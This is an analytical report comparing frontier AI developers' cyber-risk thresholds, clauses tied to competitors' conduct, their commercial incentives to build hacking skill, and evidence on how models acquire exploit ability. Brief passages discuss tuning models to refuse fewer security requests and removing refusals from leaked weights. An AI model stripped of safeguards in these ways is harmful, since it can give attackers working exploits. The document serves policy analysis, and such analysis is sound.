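The framework also says that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definitions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further rules that are not in the 2025 framework. These include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

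### Does Anthropic have a cyber threshold?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research, but none for hacking. It listed "Cyber Operations" separately, among capabilities that needed more investigation, and described the concern as a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic promised to keep assessing the risk "instead of prespecifying particular thresholds and safeguards today". It thought stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities.

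Specialists disagree about whether Anthropic's description of Cyber Operations is a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes it in a table of the Forum's members' cyber thresholds, while METR treats it as a possible future threshold. METR's reading is better, because Anthropic expressly declined to set a threshold.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, with version 3.0 taking effect in February 2026 and version 3.4 in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, but no new threshold for cyber. The list covers only changes since the previous report, so it would omit a cyber threshold that Anthropic added in February and has not changed since. Still, the policy probably has no formal cyber threshold,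 and probably had none requiring Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public when it did so in April.

Neither company needed to take the idea of tiered access from the other in 2026, because both had raised it in 2025. OpenAI listed "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards in April 2025, and Version 2.2 mentioned "tiered access controls" in May as something to consider for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

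### Why the labels do not convert

The companies' cyber risk levels can't be converted into one another because they measure different things. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, mostly by itself. Google DeepMind's level describes how much harm the model's help would add. Meta's outcomes compare the model with human criminals, for instance on whether an automated attack would cost much less than hiring someone on the black market.

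A model that can find and exploit serious flaws in ordinary business software, but fails against hardened browsers and operating systems, would probably be High rather than Critical under OpenAI's definitions. Microsoft's Critical level includes any model that gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, so the same model could easily qualify as Critical there.

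Under Meta's policy, the model might not reach any of the three outcomes. The second outcome requires finding critical flaws in popular software that has the best available protections, and the flaws must be ones that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. Under Google DeepMind's policy, the model's classification would depend on an estimate of who would use it and how much damage they would do. xAI had no level to assign the model to.

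Several frameworks define their thresholds by whether a model gives attackers "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what those words mean, so two companies could adopt the same wording and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The Forum also notes that companies don't agree on what counts as best practice in security.

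The frameworks share their main concerns. The Forum found that most cyber thresholds are based on whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it can carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up. The frameworks generally contain little about expert attackers, such as those who work for governments, although these attackers may be able to do the most damage.

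Some of the resemblance comes from open borrowing. OpenAI says in footnotes to its framework that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic wrote in February that it had published its policy partly to encourage other companies to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

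### Clauses that depend on competitors

A contingency clause makes a developer's own safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Under OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, the company may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it released Astra, arguing that Astra's own safeguards were sufficient.

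Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In version 2.2, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Indian Express reported that, under the new position, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal consensus on regulation as its reasons.

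A decent argument for such clauses is that a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the danger remains and the careful company loses its influence over what happens next. But any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most companies probably think that.

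Suppose developers A and B both measure what share of attack requests their safeguards block. A's policy requires 95% and B's requires 70%. If B releases a dangerous model first and A's policy has a clause like OpenAI's, A may be able to relax its requirement to 71%. The same would be true if A had originally required 99%, because A's minimum would depend on B's standard, which A does not control.

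The condition about overall risk might prevent this. If A has many more users than B, weaker safeguards at A could let through many more attacks. But the condition is much easier to meet if attackers can already get everything they want from B. If B publishes its weights, almost any closed model is "more protective", so the minimum A must meet is very low.

A clause about stopping can be worse if it lets a developer proceed once a rival has. In the earlier example, six developers each had a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model. If all six adopt such a clause and use it, the chance of at least one release is still 47%, the same as if they decided independently. But the other five now follow the first release, so the chance that all six release rises from one in a million to 47%, and the average number of releases rises from 0.6 to 2.8.

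A clause that permits a company to go ahead does not require it to. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Meta's thresholds depend on whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, a model that only matches what a rival has already released would not meet this test, so each release by a competitor could raise the bar for calling Meta's next model dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this in their biological thresholds by using fixed baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

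The companies have separate policies, but their decisions under those policies depend on one another. Anthropic's obligations for a dangerous model depend on what OpenAI and Google have released, and the strictest company's promise may provide no more protection than the least strict company's conduct allows.

### What the comparative studies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a business-software developer, with a median of 18%.

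The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That is three times the median and well above Anthropic's 34%. Combining near-identical frameworks would have gained very little, so the large gain shows that the companies are strong on different criteria and that none has adopted all of the best commitments.

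Most or all of the companies share many of the weaknesses. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in detail. The study also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, so the table above lists only "the company" for several developers.

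METR listed which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contained, but did not grade the frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Among the five developers compared here, only xAI had no conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge major steps such as a pause with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A condition hedged this way still counts as present in a checklist, even though it might never stop development or deployment.

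The scores are for whole frameworks, so Anthropic could come first overall without a cyber threshold. They measure what companies have written, which may not match what the companies do, and the scoring involved some subjective judgement. SaferAI helped develop the risk-management model behind its criteria, and another organisation might have weighted those criteria differently. The study came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% is for a version no longer in force.

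### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can change a commitment it dislikes. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future trust harder, both between companies and between companies and governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. But in a second post, he calls the new version a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change its contents at any time. The policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

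Defenders of the frameworks can reply that outsiders can see when a company weakens a published policy, but might not notice a change to an unwritten one. Anthropic's old pledge was in writing, so reporters could compare it with the new one and describe what the company had dropped. Anthropic also keeps a public archive of the goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows, for example, that the company set a goal on testing its own safeguards for January 2027, met it in October 2026 and then removed it from the list.

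Seeing that a company has changed its safety policy helps only if outsiders can tell what the change means. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening. Visibility also doesn't stop companies from weakening their policies. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, but a company may be able to avoid a violation by weakening the framework first.

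## Why some developers have more reason than others to build hacking skill

A company that can rewrite its own safety policy is most tempted to do so when the policy hurts its business. How much a policy on hacking hurts depends on what the company sells, who buys it, and what the company would lose if someone misused its model. The ten developers differ in all three.

### Better code and better attacks

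Every frontier developer wants a model that programs well, because customers pay for one. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the programming skills these companies invest in transfer directly to finding and exploiting software flaws.

Learning to hack probably also makes a model better at programming. A model that has learned to spot a missing length check should be less likely to leave one out of its own code, and the persistence needed for a long attack is useful in a long programming job. The size of this benefit is unclear. It matters most to a company that depends on selling coding tools, as Anthropic largely does, and least to an advertising company such as Meta.

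### Selling the skill

Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on cyberdefence in 2025. A good hacking model lets a developer sell into that market at a premium. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, against $5 and $30 for the standard GPT-5.5. A job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $375 on Mythos Preview and $80 on GPT-5.5. Some of the difference may go to running a bigger model rather than to profit.

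According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their models' hacking skills while keeping those skills from the general public.

OpenAI sells its security models through a two-tier programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue uses the company's mainline models for common defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence organisations and police forces. Amazon Web Services resells one of the specialised models, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and tells buyers they can request Red access for exploit development.

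In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the subsidy makes defence cheaper for organisations with no security budget, but also puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. Part of the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own services, so the commitment will probably cost the company less than that in cash.

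### Governments and armed forces

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

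These are small sums for a frontier developer. OpenAI's contract runs for two years, so it is worth at most $100 million a year, about a thirtieth of what the company says it earns from advertising. NATO's use would also bring in little. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts it at up to 300 billion tokens a month, which would cost between $1.5 million and $9 million at GPT-5.5's list prices, depending on the split between input and output tokens. NATO may well pay less. Its technology agency plans to use what it learns about costs to compare competing products, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

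The larger benefit is probably the goodwill of a government that can delay a release or shut a company out of a market. But armed forces do want the offensive skill. The US Army's cyber command is building AI agents to help it secure, defend or attack networks, with humans checking their work, according to its commander in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

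They also want models that rarely refuse requests. In a contract document that Biddle (2026) published in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document shows what the Pentagon wanted, whether or not OpenAI agreed to it.

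Anthropic lost Pentagon work after insisting on terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and in March it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. On 1 May it announced classified-network agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to Anthropic's rivals, a Pentagon official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

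A California court ruled for Anthropic in August on one of the two orders against it. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other a month later, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The government's evidence included one refusal by Claude to answer researchers' questions at an agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). So a refusal that a developer trained into its model as a safeguard can count against the developer as a supplier. Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

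None of this means that Anthropic objects to offensive hacking by its own government. In June the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations with help from about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The report, which Tom's Hardware summarizes in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only set the model up.

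Other reporting supports the claim that the NSA had access, though not the claim about attacks. Later that month DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer model. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, explained in May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment". A company can apparently regain some of the access it lost because of its other principles if its model is good enough at hacking.

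### What the skill costs

A closed developer spends money building and running safeguards, and it loses some customers because of them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, the model's safeguards sent risky security questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be caught too. Some customers doing that work will have gone to a rival. An open-weight developer spends almost nothing on such safeguards and loses almost no customers to them.

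The developer also has to weigh the harm it might suffer if criminals use its model. In May, Google's threat researchers confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find an unknown flaw and build an exploit that was used in a real attack, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Such a crime hurts the developer only if someone traces it to the developer's model and a court, a regulator or customers hold the company responsible. Tracing is harder when the criminal runs a downloaded copy of the model, because no company has a record of the requests.

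A government can also delay a release. Joshua Saxe, until recently Meta's technical lead for AI security, told the podcast ChinaTalk that the US government blocked Mythos and GPT-5.6 for a while because of their cyber capabilities. Saxe thinks this was a mistake, because defenders were getting more out of such models than attackers. The executive order of 2 June only asks companies to submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, and gives the government no power to block a release. Any hold must therefore have relied on some other power or on the companies' cooperation. Either way, a delay costs the developer money, because a frontier model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals.

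### A simple decision rule

These incentives can be put into a simple rule. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A developer builds the skill if

S + P > K + L

where S is the coding spillover (what hacking skill adds to the value of the developer's coding products), P is revenue from security products and government customers, K is the cost of safeguards, and L is the expected loss from misuse, sanctions or a blocked release. All four have to be in the same unit. Expected loss means the size of a loss times its probability, so a 5% chance of losing 100 gives an L of 5.

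| Developer | S + P | K + L | Builds the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, sells security tools | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| Open-weight | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Open-weight, with a higher expected loss | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 5 = 5 | No |

The open-weight developer earns little from security customers, but it spends nothing on safeguards, so it goes ahead. It would not go ahead if L rose above 3. Liability for attacks or a ban from an important market might raise L that far.

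An L of 5 would also stop the closed developer, since 6 is less than 2 + 5. But if the closed developer spends 1 more on filters and vetting, and this cuts its expected loss from 5 to 2, then 6 exceeds 3 + 2 and it builds after all. The open-weight developer can't reduce its expected loss this way, because most such safeguards stop working when someone downloads the model. A penalty that applies equally to everyone therefore deters open-weight developers more.

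### Where the rule fails

Hacking skill may come with coding skill, whether or not a developer wants it. This is the biggest problem with the rule, which treats hacking skill as something a developer chooses.

Suppose that coding skill is worth 20 to the open-weight developer and that hacking skill comes with it. The developer now compares 20 + 1 with 0 + 5, instead of 3 with 5, and will train the model. L would have to exceed 21 to stop it. A penalty big enough to discourage deliberate training in hacking could be far too small to discourage training in programming, and the developer would then have hacking skill without having decided to build it. The rule still applies to the extra work of making a model better at hacking than its coding skill alone would make it. A developer might also try to remove the hacking skill afterwards, which would make the product somewhat worse.

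The rule also leaves out losses that fall on other people, so a decision can be profitable under it and still be bad for everyone else. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients' suffering counts toward L only to the extent that the developer has to pay for it. Murphy and Stone make the same point about hacked companies, which are rarely liable for their customers' losses from a breach.

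Companies also sometimes turn down money. Anthropic may have underestimated how hard the Pentagon would retaliate, but it kept its two conditions after the threat was clear. One could broaden P to include the customers and recruits who admire a company for this, but the rule could then explain any decision after the fact and would be no use for predicting one.

Finally, the rule assumes that each developer decides alone. In practice, a developer benefits more from a skill when its rivals lack it, and is worse off without the skill when they have it.

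### Does more competition make developers less careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

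A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that exceeds 1. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose by cutting safety, so *s* falls.

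Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | *μ* = 1: two teams | *μ* = 1: five teams | *μ* = 4: two teams | *μ* = 4: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
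| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

A higher *μ* means that talent matters more relative to cutting corners, which makes every case safer. Having more teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The bottom row is closest to the AI industry. Developers publish their test scores, and Saxe described "tremendous awareness" inside the companies of how each compares with the others. He also said safety staff can find it quite hard to get their work into the models. In that row, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a rival closes half the gap, for instance by training on the leader's outputs, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2.

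The model leaves out differences between developers, assuming that all teams have the same enmity, draw their capabilities from the same distribution and want the same prize. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could vary between teams. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding a government regulator and noted that teams might need some safety just to make an AI that works. In the decision rule, these would appear as a higher L for careless companies and a higher P for careful ones. Saxe makes a similar point about the market, that nobody wants a coding agent that occasionally hacks another company.

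For hacking, the race model's worst omission is the safety precautions of every developer except the winner. Leaving them out makes sense if the first powerful AI determines everything that follows, but a developer in sixth place can do a lot of damage by publishing a capable hacking model. The model also doesn't distinguish between a sixth team that resembles Google and one that resembles DeepSeek, though that difference could matter more than whether there are five teams or six.

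### How the incentives add up for each developer

The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence above and from how each company earns its money.

| Developer | Coding (S) | Security and government sales (P) | Safeguards (K) | Expected loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | High | High | High |
| Anthropic | High | High, despite the Pentagon | High | High |
| Google | Medium | Medium, plus its own defence | Medium | High |
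| Meta | Low | Low, plus its own defence | Low for open models | Medium |
| xAI | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Chinese open-weight firms | High | Low, as far as is known | Near zero | Low, but could rise |

OpenAI has the clearest commercial reason to build the skill, and it has pursued the widest market. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that the company opened its less restricted models to vetted government bodies at every level, down to local offices. Since then, OpenAI has offered every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half price, while charging the standard price for Daybreak Red, which covers exploit validation. Discounting the entry product and charging full price for the specialised one is a sensible way to sell software. The company's expected loss has also risen this year, with California's lawsuit and the hold on GPT-5.6, but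 its sales have risen too.

Anthropic has similar gains but has chosen to pay more for safeguards. Gold contrasts its tightly controlled release of Mythos with OpenAI's wish to give broad access. Restricting access reduces Anthropic's sales, though perhaps by less than it seems, because a few large customers paying a high price are a decent market for a model that is expensive to run.

Google would have good reason to build hacking skill even if it never sold any. It makes Chrome and Android, and intelligence services regularly attack it. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it fixed before the faulty version came out. The decision rule has no term for this defensive benefit, so it has to be counted in P as money saved. Google's expected loss is also high, because an attacker could well use Gemini against Google's own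 users.

Meta also has huge services to defend, but it has less to sell. It was not among the seven companies in the Pentagon's May announcement. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, and Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. In the rule's terms, he was trying to keep L down. A serious attack traced to Glimmer would damage his argument, so Meta has a reason to keep hacking skill out of the models it gives away.

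Governments can use an open-weight model without paying its developer. Saxe said that if he were at the NSA he would be interested in adapting GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, for the agency's operations. But American companies may still be able to make money from open models. The May agreements also covered Nvidia, for its open Nemotron models, and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released a model. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that US officials increasingly regard American open models as a strategic necessity. If they continue to think so, Meta's P could rise and its L could fall.

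xAI sells coding tools, spends little on cyber safeguards judging by its published framework, and has gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Its Grok models joined the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, and Michael said that military users found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. On these incentives alone, one would expect xAI to pursue hacking skill with few reservations.

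The Chinese open-weight companies compete for programmers, so coding skill is valuable to them, and some may have found a cheap way to get it. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of running 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at coding and other skills. There is little public evidence about these companies' security sales or dealings with the Chinese state, so the low rating for P could be wrong. American courts and regulators have limited reach over them, although China's proposed export rule could raise their expected loss. Alibaba and Tencent have some of Google's reasons to want hacking skill and to worry about who else has it, because they run cloud services and platforms that they have to defend, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less to protect.

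## Trained on purpose, gained as a by-product, or removed

An open-weight developer may want a model that programs well but have good reason not to want one that hacks well. Whether it can get programming skill without hacking skill depends on how a model acquires hacking skill. People who say that a developer "trains offensive cyber capability" may mean any of four choices.

A developer can train a model directly on security tasks, such as building an exploit for a known flaw, or the model can gain hacking skill as a by-product of training on general coding and reasoning. The developer can also tune a finished model to refuse fewer security requests. Finally, it can try to reduce a model's hacking skill, usually by filtering security material out of the training data.

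| Choice | What it mainly changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training on security tasks | Raises ability | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| General coding and reasoning training | Raises ability, wanted or not | Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's account |
| Tuning a finished model to refuse less | Raises willingness | GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Filtering data or otherwise reducing the skill | Lowers ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 |

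### Ability and willingness

Ability here means how often a model succeeds at the tasks it attempts, and willingness means how often it attempts a task instead of refusing. The share of requests it completes is ability multiplied by willingness.

Suppose a closed model attempts 10% of attack requests and succeeds at 80% of those, so it completes 8%. If the developer tunes it to attempt 95%, it completes 76%, although it is no better at hacking. Now suppose an open-weight developer starts with an equally able model, halves its success rate to 40% by filtering, and doesn't train it to refuse anything. That model attempts every request and completes 40%.

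The filtered model looks worse than the untuned closed one, at 40% against 8%, but it has no refusals to remove. If the closed model's weights leaked and someone removed its refusals, its figure would rise from 8% to 80%. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has more reason to limit what a model can do than to train it to refuse.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 and has since added GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both are cyber-permissive models, which are versions tuned to refuse fewer security requests and offered to vetted users. A high completion rate for such a model is weak evidence of greater ability, because it may only reflect fewer refusals, unless the tester compares it with the standard version on tasks that both attempted. The tuning can also teach new skills if the training examples include expert security work. But OpenAI's testing of versions that hardly ever refuse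 rests on the assumption that much of the ability is already there.

Anthropic sells the same ability with two levels of restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Moonshot did the reverse with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. It tried to lower the model's cyber ability but seems to have done little to make it less willing to help with cyber requests. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that the model refused none of its cybersecurity questions on safety grounds. Alibaba's Qwen refused some.

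### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to hack?

OpenAI has been fairly open about direct training. When it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said this was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. That statement leaves open whether OpenAI also trained the model to write exploits.

Two months later Anthropic wrote that it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". It said they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, restated this as a much stronger claim, that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's sentence doesn't support that.

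Anthropic's sentence has two plausible readings. The skill may have emerged from training on other things. Or Anthropic's usual training mix may have already included some security tasks, and the company scaled up the whole mix without adding extra security tasks for this model. A company that credits a mathematics result to a "general model" isn't claiming that the model never practised mathematics, and the same may be true of security here.

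There are decent reasons to suspect the second reading. Exploits suit reinforcement learning because they are easy to check and there is plenty of free software to practise on. A developer that already trains coding agents has most of what this training requires. Anthropic also tests its models for hacking skill before release, and a company can easily turn such tests into training exercises.

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploit development, and a big jump in one narrow skill is a further reason to suspect targeted training. But a modest gain in general reliability could also produce such a jump. If an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 12% of exploits. At 97% per step, it completes about 54%.

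The best evidence about what goes into a training mix comes from Moonshot. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's exploit skill rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot attributed the rise partly to security tasks in reinforcement learning and partly to security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more selected material. Maier's account is second-hand and he wrote it with some help from AI, but The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the same two causes.

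Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. Yet the model practised security tasks, and the training rewarded it for solving them. Both can be true at a company that assembles training tasks in bulk. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once. A developer could therefore reward a model for thousands of successful exploits and still honestly deny having explicitly trained it to hack. This doesn't show that Anthropic did so, but it makes the second reading seem quite ordinary.

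Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing what share of its reinforcement learning tasks, and of the computing power used for them, involved security, for both Mythos Preview and the model before it. A share of zero for both models would support the first reading, and a similar share in a much larger run would support the second. A sharp rise in the share would mean the original statement was misleading. Anthropic would also have to define a security task, because repairing a missing length check is both security work and ordinary programming.

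Even those figures wouldn't show how much the security tasks mattered. To measure that, a developer has to train two versions of a model from the same starting point, one with the security material and one without, and compare them. This is expensive for a very large model, but a smaller one would give a useful indication. Moonshot has made such a comparison.

Where hacking skill comes from affects what to expect from other developers. If it comes from being good at programming, every developer that catches up in coding will get it, and the single-actor assumption will hold for ability. If it comes mostly from security tasks in the training data, each developer can choose how much of it to give its models.

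### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot removed security-related material from mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained with that material included.

The comparison used Moonshot's own test, built on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with normal protections switched on. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack. The test therefore measures exploit development more than vulnerability discovery.

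The scores below, except the one for GLM-5.3, come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The GLM-5.3 score comes from Moonshot's full table of results, which the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) published in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
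| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. All five figures match a whole number of tasks out of 21, and no smaller total fits. A test of 42 tasks would also fit, but only if every model happened to solve an even number of them.

If the test does have 21 tasks, the 9.5-point reduction that most of the press coverage repeated is a difference of two tasks. The filtered version of K3.1 Pro would have failed four tasks and the other version two. If filtering had no effect and the six failures fell at random between the versions, the filtered version would get at least four of them about a third of the time. So Moonshot's figures are compatible with either a useful reduction or none.

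Despite the filtering, the released model solved ten more tasks than Kimi K3, a rise much too large to be luck. If the 9.5-point difference is real, filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made over K3. Colville concludes that filtering slows gains in hacking skill but doesn't stop them while general coding ability keeps improving. There is good evidence that filtering doesn't stop the gains, but the evidence that it slows them is a difference of only two tasks.

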